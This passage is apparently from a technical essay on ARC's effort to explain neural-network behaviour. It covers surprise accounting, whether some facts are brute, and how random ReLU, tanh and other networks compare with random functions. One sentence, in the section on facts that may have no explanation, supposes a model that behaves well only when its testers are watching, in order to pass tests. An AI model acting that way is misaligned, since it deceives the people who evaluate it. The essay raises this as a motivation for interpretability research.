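Related outputs also make large deviations more likely. If the 256 outputs come in 16 blocks of 16, and the outputs within a block are always equal, the standard deviation of the number of TRUE outputs is 32 instead of 8, and a count of at least 160 carries about 2 bits of surprise instead of 15. The blocks would be the real discovery, but a researcher who assumed independent outputs would look for a special reason why this circuit had so many TRUE outputs.

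Surprise accounting also looks much like minimum description length (MDL), an older principle of choosing the model with the shortest two-part description, of the kind discussed in the previous section. ARC notes that its formula resembles the Bayesian information criterion, a statistical score that also penalises a model for both complexity and poor fit.

ARC argues that MDL serves a different purpose from surprise accounting. Given the circuit's 256 outputs as data, MDL would choose a circuit that ignores its inputs and always outputs TRUE. That is the shortest description of the outputs, but it doesn't explain why the actual circuit, with its 15 haphazard-looking gates, never outputs FALSE. With surprise accounting, we take the actual circuit as given and look for the reason in its wiring.

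### Facts that may have no explanation

David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, doubts that ARC can decide which facts need explaining. ARC recommends his posts about the obstacles to its research for readers who want to understand the objections. His main example is that GPT-2, an early language model, follows the word "Barack" with "Obama". The reasons a man of that name became president lie in American history, not in the network, so an explanation of the network has to take it as a brute fact that the two words go together in the training data.

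Matolcsi argues that if we accept some brute facts, we need a way to tell them from facts that have an explanation. Otherwise someone could call it a brute fact that a model behaves well whenever its testers ask it to, and fail to notice if it did so only to pass the tests. When he wrote, ARC hoped to avoid having to make this distinction by having a program search for explanations with limited compute, guided by a score for how much each fact mattered. Matolcsi doubted that anyone could design such a score. A model might have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without learning any theory that connects them. A program rewarded for finding deeper explanations might use up its compute deriving Newton's theory of gravity, which the model never learned.

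Paul Christiano, who returned to ARC as executive director (*Returning to ARC*), replied in 2026 that ARC had changed its position. It had once expected to treat some logical facts as brute, such as a queen in chess being worth nine pawns. It now expects to explain everything about a purely computational system, and to need brute facts only when data come from an unknown source. For example, given a chess-playing network and an opponent, an estimator should be able to predict, more accurately than by playing out a set of games, how much losing a queen reduces the chance of winning.

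On this view, ARC no longer has to decide which details deserve an explanation. The explanation string describes the structure a network has learned, so it can be empty for a random network. The estimator handles unstructured details by computing for longer. In the discussion of *Returning to ARC*, Christiano calls the amount of unstructured detail in a model's behaviour "exponential" and says that ARC wants algorithms that capture more of it the longer they run.

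Christiano's claim that everything computational has an explanation is weaker than it sounds, because it includes facts that an estimator can only calculate. For example, an estimator can derive the 49 per cent in the circuit with ten relevant inputs from the circuit itself, but there is no reason why it is 49 and not 51. Christiano also says that no explanation of a randomly drawn function's input-output pairs is shorter than the pairs themselves. He and Matolcsi therefore agree that some details have no reason behind them, but they disagree about whether a program can explain a trained network without someone first deciding which details those are.

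The reply describes a plan for trained networks, and in the same discussion Christiano says that ARC cannot yet explain even the simplest of them to its own standard. Matolcsi's hardest cases don't arise in random networks, which have never seen any data and so can't have learned that "Obama" follows "Barack". Any regularity in their outputs must come from the architecture, the initialisation rule, the random values of the weights, or someone's choice of which network to keep.

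## Does a random network behave like a random function?

A random function has no regularities except those that arise by chance. No network of ordinary size can behave this way on every input, because its weights hold too few bits. Suppose we give one of the 256-wide networks that Wu and colleagues tested 256 yes-or-no inputs, and record only whether one of its outputs is positive. The inputs have 2²⁵⁶ (about 10⁷⁷) combinations, so a random yes-or-no function is a table of about 10⁷⁷ coin tosses. The weights, rounded as before, take about 3.5 million bits, so they can specify at most about 2^(3.5 million) different tables.

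The shortage appears even on a small part of the full table. On 4 million inputs, all the possible networks together can produce fewer than one in 2⁵⁰⁰˙⁰⁰⁰ of the patterns that coin tosses could produce. Rounding the weights more finely would raise the limit a little, but each weight would need more than 10⁷¹ bits for the networks to cover every table.

A random network can therefore look random only on a modest set of inputs. Whether it does depends on how closely its outputs on different inputs are related. For very wide networks, a nearly complete theory describes this relationship.

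### Very wide networks are Gaussian processes

The output of a network with one hidden layer is the sum of each hidden unit's value times its output weight. Each unit has its own random weights, so the terms are independent, and by the central limit theorem a sum of many such terms is close to Gaussian. The small network from the first section has only two terms, and its output is far from Gaussian. For any given input, each of its hidden units is off with probability ½, so the output is exactly 0 with probability ¼. With 256 hidden units, that probability falls to 2⁻²⁵⁶.

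In 1994 Radford Neal applied the same argument to several inputs at once and showed that the outputs of an infinitely wide network on any finite set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. A random function with this property is called a Gaussian process. *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* (Lee, Bahri and colleagues, 2017) extended the result to deep networks by letting the layers become infinitely wide one after another. Once the pre-activations in one layer are Gaussian and independent across units, those in the next layer are sums of many independent terms, so they become Gaussian too.

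The outputs have mean zero because the weights do. A joint Gaussian distribution with mean zero is specified by its variances and correlations, and jointly Gaussian numbers with zero correlation are independent. So to tell whether a very wide network behaves like a random function, we only need the correlation between its outputs on each pair of inputs. If every correlation is zero, the outputs are independent draws from a Gaussian, like those of a random function.

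These correlations are averages over weights. In a single wide network, each of the n units in a layer has its own pair of pre-activations for the two inputs, and these pairs are nearly independent samples from the same distribution. The correlation measured across the units should therefore be close to the theoretical value. Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, confirmed this in simulations of tanh networks with 1,000 units per layer.

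### How the correlation changes at each layer

In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) choose settings that make the correlation easy to follow. They scale every input so that its entries have mean square 1, set all biases to zero, and choose the weight variance so that every pre-activation has variance 1. For ReLU, the weight variance is then the usual 2/n after the first layer.

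Two inputs start with a correlation ρ, the average product of their matching entries. If all the entries are 1 or −1, a correlation of 0.5 means that the inputs agree in three-quarters of their entries. After one hidden layer the correlation becomes

C(ρ) = E[φ(z)φ(z′)] / E[φ(z)²],

where φ is the activation function, z and z′ are standard Gaussian numbers with correlation ρ, and E stands for the average. Applying C once for each hidden layer gives the correlation between the outputs.

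To work out C, we write the activation function as a weighted sum of Hermite polynomials, φ = a₀He₀ + a₁He₁ + a₂He₂ + …. The first few are

- He₀(z) = 1,
- He₁(z) = z,
- He₂(z) = z² − 1,
- He₃(z) = z³ − 3z.

The product of two different Hermite polynomials, one applied to z and the other to z′, averages to zero. The product of matching ones, Heₖ(z)Heₖ(z′), averages to k!ρᵏ. When we multiply out φ(z)φ(z′), only the matching terms are left:

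C(ρ) = p₀ + p₁ρ + p₂ρ² + p₃ρ³ + …, where pₖ = k!aₖ² / E[φ(z)²].

The coefficients pₖ are non-negative, and they add up to 1 because identical inputs stay identical, which makes C(1) = 1. We can therefore read each pₖ as a share of the activation function's average square. The share p₀ comes from the function's mean, p₁ from its linear part, and the others from its nonlinear parts. Daniely, Frostig and Singer (2016) had already derived this formula in *Toward Deeper Understanding of Neural Networks*.

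The mean of the activation function is the same for every input, so its share, p₀, makes outputs more alike however different the inputs were. The straight-line part passes the correlation on unchanged. The bends weaken it, because ρ² and ρ³ are closer to zero than ρ is.

### Activation functions with zero mean

Dunbar and Aaronson proved that, under these settings, the correlation decays exponentially with depth exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and has mean zero for a standard Gaussian input (p₀ = 0).

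This follows from the formula for C. If p₀ is positive, two uncorrelated inputs have correlation p₀ after one hidden layer, so the correlation can't converge to zero. If p₀ is zero, every remaining term contains at least one factor of ρ. C(ρ) is then closer to zero than ρ, unless the activation function is a multiple of z, in which case p₁ = 1 and the correlation stays the same. Once the correlation is small, the higher powers of ρ hardly matter and each layer multiplies the correlation by about p₁.

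Tanh meets the condition because its positive and negative halves cancel. ReLU does not, since it is never negative and has a mean of 1/√(2π), or about 0.4. GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU, doesn't meet it either. Subtracting the mean from ReLU or GELU makes it qualify.

For ReLU, the formula has a closed form that Lee and colleagues give in their appendix. With Dunbar and Aaronson's settings it becomes

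C(ρ) = [√(1 − ρ²) + (π − arccos ρ)ρ] / π.

The table applies it to two inputs with correlation 0.5 and also shows the probability that the two outputs have the same sign, which would be 50 per cent for a random function.

| Hidden layers | Correlation, ReLU | Same sign | Correlation, shifted ReLU | Same sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 67% | 0.5 | 67% |
| 1 | 0.609 | 71% | 0.426 | 64% |
| 2 | 0.684 | 74% | 0.356 | 62% |
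| 3 | 0.738 | 76% | 0.291 | 59% |

With plain ReLU, the correlation between two unrelated inputs rises from 0 to 0.318, 0.494 and 0.605 after one, two and three hidden layers. The first value is p₀ = 1/π, and it explains the size of the offset that Luther and Seung found after one ReLU, about 32 per cent of the variance. The offset arises because each unit in the next layer multiplies the ReLU's mean output by the sum of its own incoming weights.

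A network that meets the condition may still need many layers to look random, depending on its activation function. When correlations are small, each shifted ReLU layer multiplies them by about 0.73, so they halve in a little over two layers. Each tanh layer multiplies them by about 0.93, so halving takes nine or ten layers.

Nearly identical inputs need even more layers to become decorrelated. Two inputs that differ in one of 256 entries have a correlation of 0.992. In a very wide shifted-ReLU network with four hidden layers, their outputs would still have a correlation of about 0.97, and reducing this to 0.5 would take about fifteen hidden layers. So a network of moderate depth can look close to random on scattered inputs while giving nearly the same output on neighbouring ones.

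### Other limits for the correlation

Others had studied the limit of the correlation before Dunbar and Aaronson. *On the impact of activation and normalization in obtaining isometric embeddings* (2023) showed that the correlation tends to zero for activation functions with zero mean. *Emergence of Globally Attracting Fixed Points in Deep Neural Networks* (Joudaki and Hofmann, 2024) then covered every nonlinear activation function in the limit of infinite width. It proved that, unless the inputs start with a correlation of exactly 1 or −1, the correlation approaches a single limit, which depends on the activation function but not on the inputs.

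If p₀ is positive, that limit depends on the slope of C at ρ = 1, which shows whether a small difference between inputs grows or shrinks at each layer. The correlation approaches 1 exponentially fast when the slope is less than 1, and much more slowly when the slope is exactly 1. When the slope is greater than 1, the correlation approaches a value between 0 and 1.

The function φ(z) = z² is an example of the last case. Since z² = He₀ + He₂, C(ρ) = 1/3 + (2/3)ρ², and the slope at 1 is 4/3. Repeatedly applying C takes a correlation of 0 to 0.333, then 0.407, then 0.444, and a correlation of 0.8 to 0.76, then 0.718. Both sequences approach 0.5.

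Differentiating the closed form for ReLU gives a slope of (π − arccos ρ)/π, which is exactly 1 at ρ = 1, so ReLU belongs to the slow case. Inputs that start at a correlation of 0.5 reach about 0.99 after fifty layers, which agrees with Luther and Seung's finding that the differences between inputs fade more slowly than exponentially. Joudaki and Hofmann instead say that ReLU's slope is below 1, which would make the outputs on different inputs numerically identical after a finite number of layers. For GELU the slope is about 1.07, so its correlations settle somewhat below 1.

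### Ordered and chaotic phases

The theorem holds for only one variance of the weights and no biases. Poole and colleagues had earlier let both variances change, drawing each weight with variance σ_w²/n and each bias with variance σ_b². A bias is the same for every input, so it raises the correlation just as p₀ does.

The slope of the correlation map at 1 again decides what happens to nearby inputs. Poole and colleagues call it χ₁:

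χ₁ = σ_w² E[φ′(√q z)²],

where φ′ is the derivative of the activation function and q is the variance that the pre-activations settle to after a few layers. If χ₁ is less than 1, the network is in the ordered phase, where all inputs become more alike from layer to layer until their correlation reaches 1. If χ₁ is greater than 1, the network is in the chaotic phase, where nearby inputs become less alike.

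A tanh network with some bias is in the ordered phase when its weights are small. Increasing σ_w moves it into the chaotic phase, where the correlation settles below 1. This limit falls towards zero as the weights grow relative to the biases. In simulations by Poole and colleagues, the correlation usually took about 20 layers to approach its limit, and the variance took about four.

Under Dunbar and Aaronson's settings, χ₁ equals p₁ + 2p₂ + 3p₃ + …. If p₀ is zero, the shares from p₁ upwards add up to 1, so χ₁ is greater than 1 for any nonlinear activation function. Every nonlinear network that satisfies the zero-mean condition is therefore in the chaotic phase. But a network in the chaotic phase need not resemble a random function. With z² as the activation function, χ₁ is 4/3, so nearby inputs separate, but the outputs on any two inputs keep a correlation of about 0.5. ReLU networks have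 no chaotic phase. Lee and colleagues report that all inputs end up with a correlation of 1, whatever the variances of the weights and biases.

*Deep Information Propagation* (Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues, 2016) derives how fast the correlation approaches its limit. The remaining difference shrinks in proportion to e^(−ℓ/ξ), where ℓ is the number of layers and ξ is a depth scale. In the ordered phase ξ = −1/ln χ₁, which is about 9.5 layers for χ₁ = 0.9 and about 100 for χ₁ = 0.99. The depth scale becomes infinite on the boundary between the phases.

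Schoenholz and colleagues trained networks of many depths to classify handwritten digits and small photographs, and training succeeded only when the depth was not much larger than ξ. Training relies on the network's outputs reflecting which inputs are similar, and a network much deeper than ξ loses that information. In the chaotic phase, a network deep enough to resemble a random function is therefore a poor starting point for learning.

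### Networks of finite width

Real networks have finite width, so their outputs on two inputs can be dependent even when they are uncorrelated. If a network's hidden units happen to have unusually large values on both inputs, both outputs will tend to be far from zero, although their signs may be unrelated. Lee and colleagues show that once the average squares and products of the hidden values are known, the next layer's pre-activations are exactly Gaussian at any width n. The network departs from a Gaussian process because those averages vary randomly, and their variance shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

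Dunbar and Aaronson allow for this by using an expansion in powers of 1/n from a 2022 textbook by Roberts, Yaida and Hanin. They ignore the terms in 1/n² and beyond, so their theorem depends on these terms staying small. The theorem also treats the depth as constant, although the 1/n terms may grow with depth. They say that, for most activation functions, the width must grow exponentially with depth for the whole distribution of outputs to become exponentially close to independent Gaussians as depth increases.

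In a shifted-ReLU network, twenty layers multiply a small correlation by about 0.002, and forty layers by about 0.000004. If the finite-width correction at width n were exactly 1/n, the network would need a width of about 500 to make the correction as small as the twenty-layer figure, and about 240,000 for the forty-layer figure. The useful depth grows only with the logarithm of the width, so the dependence between outputs shrinks only as a power of the width. Dunbar and Aaronson contrast this with random reversible circuits, for which other researchers have proved exponentially small dependence. They had hoped to replace those circuits with random neural networks in an ARC conjecture about whether very improbable behaviours have reasons.

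The infinite-width theory can still be useful at ordinary sizes. *Universal Scaling Laws of Absorbing Phase Transitions in Artificial Deep Neural Networks* (2023) treats the infinitely wide network as a good starting point for understanding networks of practical width. Wu and colleagues conjecture a bound on the error in their estimates of a network's average output. The bound depends on depth divided by width, which is only 1/64 for their networks with four hidden layers of width 256.

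### Exact symmetries and averages over many inputs

The theorem also requires a fixed set of inputs in which none is a multiple of another. This excludes cases where the architecture forces an exact relation between two outputs. For example, in a tanh network without biases, negating the input negates the output, at any depth and width. The set of all inputs with entries of 1 or −1 contains the negative of each of its members, so the network's average output over that set is exactly 0. A random function would almost never average exactly 0, but this symmetry gives a short explanation of why the network does.

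Even without an exact symmetry, small correlations add up when we average over many inputs. If N outputs each have variance 1 and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

1/N + (1 − 1/N)ρ.

The first term disappears as N grows, but the second does not. For a random function on 256 yes-or-no inputs, every ρ is zero and the average output has a standard deviation of 2⁻¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. For a shifted-ReLU network with one hidden layer of any width, two randomly chosen inputs typically have a correlation of about +1/16 or −1/16. The term p₂ρ² is positive for either sign, so the outputs have an average correlation of about 0.0009. This is very hard to notice in any one pair, but it gives the average output a standard deviation of 0.03, about 10³⁷ times the random function's.

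With plain ReLU the effect is much larger. In a very wide network with four hidden layers, the outputs on two unrelated inputs have a correlation of about 0.68, so the network's average output has a standard deviation of about 0.8 across networks, compared with 1 for a single output. Most of the difference between two such networks' outputs is therefore an offset shared by nearly all inputs. If these networks were random functions, 0 would be an almost perfect estimate of every network's average output. Because they are not, Wu and colleagues had to use the weights to estimate each average.

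### Choosing inputs after seeing the weights

Dunbar and Aaronson fix the inputs before drawing the weights. A harder test lets someone study the weights and then look for inputs that show the network isn't a random function. *Collision Resistance of Single-Layer Neural Nets* (Benedetti, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2026) examines one version, in which the aim is to find two different inputs with the same output. For a random function with 256 yes-or-no outputs, this would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts.

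Their simplest network has a single layer of random weights and an activation function that keeps only the sign, so every output is 1 or −1. The sign function has zero mean, and over three layers it reduces a correlation of 0.5 to 0.333, then 0.216, then 0.139, which is faster than shifted ReLU. By the theorem's test, a deep and wide network of this kind should look random.

But someone who knows the weights can pick a random input, compute its output, and search for another input that gives the same output. Benedetti and colleagues give heuristic evidence, but no proof, that message-passing algorithms, which repeatedly update a guess for each entry of the input, succeed with reasonable probability when there are at most about 1.1 times as many outputs as inputs. This range includes networks with equal numbers of inputs and outputs, such as those that Dunbar and Aaronson study. Adding layers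 doesn't prevent this, because two inputs that give the same values after the first layer also give the same values after every later one.

Benedetti and colleagues prove that a simple method finds two different inputs with the same output when the network has far fewer output entries than input entries. The method starts by giving the two inputs opposite entries, so they differ. It then gives them the same remaining entries, choosing each one to push all the pre-activations upwards. If every pre-activation ends up positive for both inputs, every output entry is 1 for both.

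This method relies on the activation function being constant for large positive values. Benedetti and colleagues therefore also studied units that switch between 1 and −1 many times, at randomly chosen points over a wide range. They prove that, for these units, any algorithm that fixes the inputs one entry at a time, without revising earlier entries, has an exponentially small chance of finding two substantially different inputs with the same output. They conjecture that other fast algorithms would also fail when the number of outputs is close enough to the number of inputs, but nobody has proved this.

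## Is the function a random network computes unusually simple?

The weights of a random network are almost impossible to compress, but the function they compute may still be simple. If a network's output is positive for every input, "always yes" fully describes its yes-or-no behaviour, however many random weights it has. Whether such functions are common depends on how weight settings map to functions.

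*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) studied this correspondence in a network small enough for the same function to appear repeatedly. The network has seven yes-or-no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units each, and one yes-or-no output. The inputs have 2⁷ = 128 combinations, so each function is a table of 128 entries. There are 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) possible functions, and the network can compute almost all of them.

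The network has 1,920 weights. If we record each one in 10 bits, there are 2¹⁹²⁰⁰ possible settings of the weights, so a great many settings must give the same function. The number of settings varies enormously from one function to another, so drawing the weights at random is not equivalent to drawing every function with equal probability.

### How often each function turns up

Valle Pérez and colleagues drew up to 10¹⁰ sets of weights and counted how often each function appeared. With equal shares, the chance of seeing any function twice would have been less than one in 10¹⁸. Instead, some functions came up again and again. When they ranked the functions by frequency, the probability of the function at rank r was close to

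P(r) = 1/(r ln 2¹²⁸) ≈ 1/(89r).

This pattern, in which probability is inversely proportional to rank, is called Zipf's law. The formula gives the most common function a probability of about 1.1 per cent. If it holds down to the last rank, the probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude, but 10¹⁰ draws can reveal only the first ten of those orders.

To measure complexity, Valle Pérez and colleagues wrote each function's 128 outputs as a string and applied Lempel-Ziv compression, which builds a dictionary of the patterns in the string. A repetitive string needs only a small dictionary, so it has low complexity. All the high-probability functions had low complexity by this measure. Probability also correlated with the size of the smallest logical formula for the function, and with how sensitive its output was to changes in the input. Drawing the weights from different distributions made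 very little difference.

We can reproduce much of this pattern from what we already know about ReLU networks. After two hidden layers, a very wide network's outputs on unrelated inputs have a correlation of 0.494. Suppose, as a simplification, that every pair of the 128 outputs has a correlation of exactly 0.5. Each output is then the sum of two Gaussian numbers of equal variance, an offset shared by all inputs and a number specific to that input. The output is positive when its specific number is greater than minus the offset. Minus the offset and the 128 specific numbers are 129 independent draws from the same distribution, so minus the offset is equally likely to have any rank among them. The number of positive outputs is therefore equally likely to be anything from 0 to 128. In a random function, it would nearly always be between 40 and 88.

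| Outputs that differ from the rest | Functions of this kind | Probability of each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 in 129 |
| 1 | 256 | 1 in 16,512 |
| 2 | 16,256 | about 1 in a million |
| 64 (an even split) | 2.4 × 10³⁷ | 3 × 10⁻⁴⁰ |

If all functions were equally likely, each would have a probability of 3 × 10⁻³⁹. The simplified model moves a little probability from each of the many evenly split functions to the few nearly constant ones. The result is close to Zipf's law, which predicts a probability of 1 in 11,500 for the function ranked 130th, in the middle of the second row.

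Mingard (2025), in *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, recorded the yes-or-no labels that random networks gave to 20 or 100 inputs and found Zipf's law in several designs, including convolutional networks and transformers. He uses a model with equal correlations to explain why the law is so widespread. But he points out that this model contains no information about which inputs are similar, so following Zipf's law does not by itself make a network a good starting point for learning. The designs also differed in which functions they computed often.

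Depth makes nearly constant functions even more common. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) proves this for infinitely wide ReLU networks. A function has low entropy when it gives one of its two answers much more often than the other. In the simplified model, the chance that all 128 outputs have the same sign is 1.6 per cent at a correlation of 0.5. It rises to roughly 9 per cent at 0.68, the correlation that unrelated inputs reach after four hidden layers.

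### A limit on the probability of complex functions

Valle Pérez and colleagues compared their measurements with a bound from algorithmic information theory:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b).

Here P(f) is the probability that random weights give the function f, and K(f) is an estimate of its Kolmogorov complexity. The constants a and b depend on the architecture but not on f. If a is 1, each additional bit of complexity halves the highest probability a function can have.

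The argument for the bound resembles the earlier one about compressing weights. Someone who knows the architecture and the initialisation rule can work out P(f) and so describe f in about −log₂ P(f) bits. If f has no description shorter than K bits, its probability therefore can't be much greater than 2⁻ᴷ.

A full description must also include the architecture and the initialisation rule, which might take a few hundred bits. That is negligible for a very large table but longer than the 128-bit table of the seven-input network, so the support for the bound in that case comes mainly from the measurements. The theory limits how the probabilities can vary if they are unequal but, as Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge, does not prove that they are.

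### Simple functions that almost never occur

The bound is only an upper limit, so a simple function can be far less probable than the bound. The standard example is parity, which outputs 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. A very short program computes it, yet changing any single input changes the output. De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2018), in *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions*, conclude from their theorems about wide ReLU networks that the probability of parity is exponentially small in the number of inputs.

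Such exceptions are common enough to have a name, "low complexity, low probability" outputs. The bound predicts their probabilities badly, and *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications* (2022) treats this as a weakness of the bound. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* (2019) describes these outputs as simple patterns that a particular process is bad at generating, and shows why few random draws land on them.

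Suppose parity takes K bits to describe but has a probability of only 2^(−K−Δ). We can specify any set of weights that computes parity by naming parity and then giving the set's position in a list of all the sets that compute it. This list is short enough that the description is about Δ bits shorter than one for a typical set of weights. The chance of drawing weights that can be compressed this much is at most about 2^(−Δ). Most draws therefore give functions whose probability is fairly close to the bound, even if many simple functions have probabilities far below it.

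Whether parity counts as simple also depends on the measure. Mingard analysed a network whose first-layer weights can only be −1, 0 or 1, so that each set of weights corresponds to a logical formula made of AND clauses joined by ORs. He measured a function's complexity by the length of its shortest such formula. For seven inputs, parity needs 64 clauses of seven terms each, which makes it the most complex function by this measure. For four inputs, 10⁸ random draws produced all but 631 of the 65,536 possible functions. Constant functions were the most common. Parity functions, including those that depend on only some of the inputs, were rarer than other functions with formulas of the same length, so Mingard's measure does not fully predict their probability either.

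### How far away is a different answer?

De Palma and colleagues measured simplicity more directly, by how many entries of an input have to change before the answer changes. Each input is a string of n entries, each 1 or −1, and the answer is the sign of the network's output. For a random function, at least one of the n strings that differ from the input in a single entry almost certainly gets a different answer, so the nearest string with a different answer is at distance 1. If we instead flip randomly chosen entries one after another, each flip has an even chance of giving a different answer from the original, so it takes two flips on average to get one.

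For very wide ReLU networks and large n, De Palma and colleagues proved that the nearest string with a different answer is, on average, at least

√(n / (2π ln n))

flips away. They also proved that the average number of random flips needed grows in proportion to n. Their simulations of networks with two hidden layers matched the constant in the formula to within 1.5 per cent and gave about n/3 for random flips.

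A rough calculation explains the growth in proportion to n. Flipping one entry lowers the correlation between the two inputs from 1 to 1 − 2/n. In a ReLU network without biases, the correlation map has slope 1 where the correlation is 1, so the outputs also have a correlation of about 1 − 2/n. If each output has variance 1, the difference between them has variance 4/n. If we treat the changes from successive flips as independent, it takes about n/4 flips for the total change to become as large as a typical output and reverse its sign.

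Someone who chooses which entries to flip can change a random ReLU network's answer with far fewer flips than random flipping needs, because they can pick the entries that push the output fastest towards zero. With n = 256, the formula gives a distance of 2.7, compared with n/3, or about 85, for random flips.

The theorems hold for other activation functions, but the constants can be much smaller. For tanh with large weights, the constant in the distance formula can shrink exponentially with the number of layers, so a deep tanh network of ordinary size may be nearly as sensitive as a random function.

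### Which parts of the design matter

In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) asked whether simplicity is a property of neural networks in general or of the components that engineers usually choose. They gave random networks two continuous inputs, evaluated them on a 64 × 64 grid, and treated each network's outputs as a grey-scale picture. A simple function looks like a smooth gradient, and a complex one looks like television static.

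They measured complexity in three ways:

- the average frequency of the waves that add up to the picture;
- the average degree of the polynomials that add up to it;
- the size of its Lempel-Ziv dictionary, after rounding the outputs to ten levels.

The three measures agreed closely. With ReLU units, almost every random network computed a simple function, and neither greater depth nor larger weights changed this. With tanh, Gaussian or sine units, complexity rose sharply with both depth and weight size. It makes sense that weight size didn't matter for ReLU units, because their output scales with their input, so larger weights mainly stretch the network's output without adding detail. Larger weights push tanh units into the flat parts of their curve, which creates sharp steps in the network's output.

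Teney and colleagues then added other common components. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, kept complexity low for every activation function at any depth. Layer normalisation, which rescales the values in a layer to have mean 0 and variance 1, almost removed the effect of weight size. Multiplying internal values together, as the attention layers of transformers do, raised complexity even with ReLU units. The width of the network did not affect complexity.

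Not every random network computes a simple function. A network that adds up sine waves of fixed frequencies with random strengths has no bias towards low frequencies, and its random functions look like static. Gradient descent can train it, but it is practically useless for generalising to new inputs.

They also tested untrained networks with GPT-2's architecture. For each of 1,000 runs, they drew new weights, supplied one random token (a word or part of a word) and had the network generate 100 more, choosing the most likely token each time. The sequences were fairly repetitive on average. Replacing GPT-2's usual activation function with ReLU made them simpler, while tanh or sine made them more complex. The simplicity can't have come from language data, because the networks were untrained.

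### Making the weights larger

Tanh networks allow a more controlled test, because changing the size of their initial weights changes the bias towards simple functions without changing the architecture. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023; published in *Nature Communications* in 2025), Mingard, Rees and colleagues returned to the seven-input problem with tanh networks that had ten layers of 40 units each. They raised σ_w, which sets the standard deviation of the weights, from 1 to 8, taking the networks far into the chaotic phase.

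To interpret the results, we have to distinguish the probability of a single function from the total probability of all functions with the same complexity. There are about 2ᴷ functions of complexity K. If each has a probability proportional to 2^(−aK), their total probability is proportional to 2^((1−a)K). When a is 1, the growing number of functions cancels their falling probabilities, and all levels of complexity are equally likely. When a is 0.9, the total grows about a thousandfold over 100 bits of complexity, so a typical network computes a complex function even though each simple function is more likely than each complex one. *Exploring simplicity bias in 1D dynamical systems* (2024) makes the same distinction for sequences produced by simple equations.

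With σ_w = 1, the networks' functions were spread almost evenly over the levels of complexity, and ReLU networks behaved almost identically. Teney and colleagues saw a more extreme result, with virtually every ReLU network being simple, but their grid of neighbouring points favours smooth functions more than a table of seven yes-or-no inputs does. An even spread is still very different from what choosing functions at random would give. With an ideal measure of complexity, a random function of seven inputs has a probability of about 2⁻⁶⁴ of having complexity 64 or less, whereas an even spread from 0 to 128 makes that probability about one half.

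With σ_w = 8, the typical function was complex. Mingard and colleagues estimate that the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function. But the average function's probability was only about 3 × 10⁻³⁹, so each of the simplest functions had a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. Even this large bias towards individual simple functions was far too weak to make simple functions common.

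They then trained networks on 64 of the 128 possible inputs and tested them on the other 64. When the target function was simple, networks that started with σ_w = 8 made many more errors than those that started with σ_w = 1. Both did badly when the target was very complex. A function picked at random, with equal chances, from all those that fit the training data did no better than guessing. Larger initial weights also led to more errors on handwritten digits and small photographs, where there are too many possible functions to list.

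This is good evidence that the bias matters for learning, though it does not completely isolate the effect of simplicity. Schoenholz and colleagues found that larger weights can also make a deep network hard to train. But Mingard and colleagues' networks did fit their training data, so a failure to train can't explain the errors on the seven-input problem.

### How far the measurements reach

Most of these experiments use very small inputs because the number of possible functions grows quickly with input size. With seven yes-or-no inputs, common functions repeat across random networks, but with 256, no two random networks are likely to compute the same function. Valle Pérez and colleagues therefore tested a four-layer convolutional network on just 1,000 photographs. The probability of a set of labels again fell as its complexity rose, but labels for 1,000 photographs reveal little about the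 rest of the function. De Palma and colleagues' theorems cover long inputs, though only for very wide networks and one kind of simplicity.

No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity, so all the experiments use substitutes. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) points this out in its review of the field, though it accepts that architecture and initialisation are sources of bias. The substitutes usually agree, but they can disagree about particular functions, such as parity. A single number may also miss important differences. Teney and colleagues, for example, found that different activation functions produced recognisably different pictures even at the same measured complexity.

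*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) defends simplicity bias as an explanation partly because it depends only on the architecture, the initialisation rule and the measure of complexity. Together, these determine each function's probability and complexity. Whether a network generalises well also depends on the task, so a claim that most settings of the weights "generalise well" is incomplete unless it specifies the task. Simplicity bias is therefore better suited to explaining random networks, which have no task.

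### What we should expect from a random network

We should expect a random ReLU network to give similar outputs for similar inputs, and often to give nearly all inputs the same answer. For many common architectures, then, it is wrong to assume by default that the network computes a function chosen at random. If we extend the simplified model to four hidden layers, with a correlation of 0.68, half of all networks give the same answer to at least 84 per cent of unrelated inputs.

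Francazi, Lucchi and Baity-Jesi (2023), in *Initial Guessing Bias*, analysed the same effect in classifiers. They proved that an untrained network's design can lead it to put every input in the same class, depending on the activation function, the depth, how the data is prepared and whether the network uses max-pooling (layers that keep only the largest of several values). So if an untrained image classifier labels every photograph "dog", its design can explain this without any representation of dogs in its weights.

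Suppose a network with seven yes-or-no inputs gives the same answer for all 128 combinations. If every function were equally likely, this result would carry 127 bits of surprise. In the simplified model of a ReLU network with two hidden layers, the probability of this result is 2/129, so it carries about 6 bits. The architecture and the initialisation rule, which are the same for every network of this kind, account for the other 121 bits. The particular weights determine whether the answer is yes or no, but we don't need to study them to understand why a constant answer is this likely.

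In a ten-layer tanh network with σ_w = 8, the same behaviour would have about 44 bits of surprise, based on Mingard and colleagues' estimate for the simplest functions, and the architecture would no longer explain it. We would then have good reason to ask whether someone had selected that network or whether its weights had some unusual structure.

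## What does an explanation of one particular random network look like?

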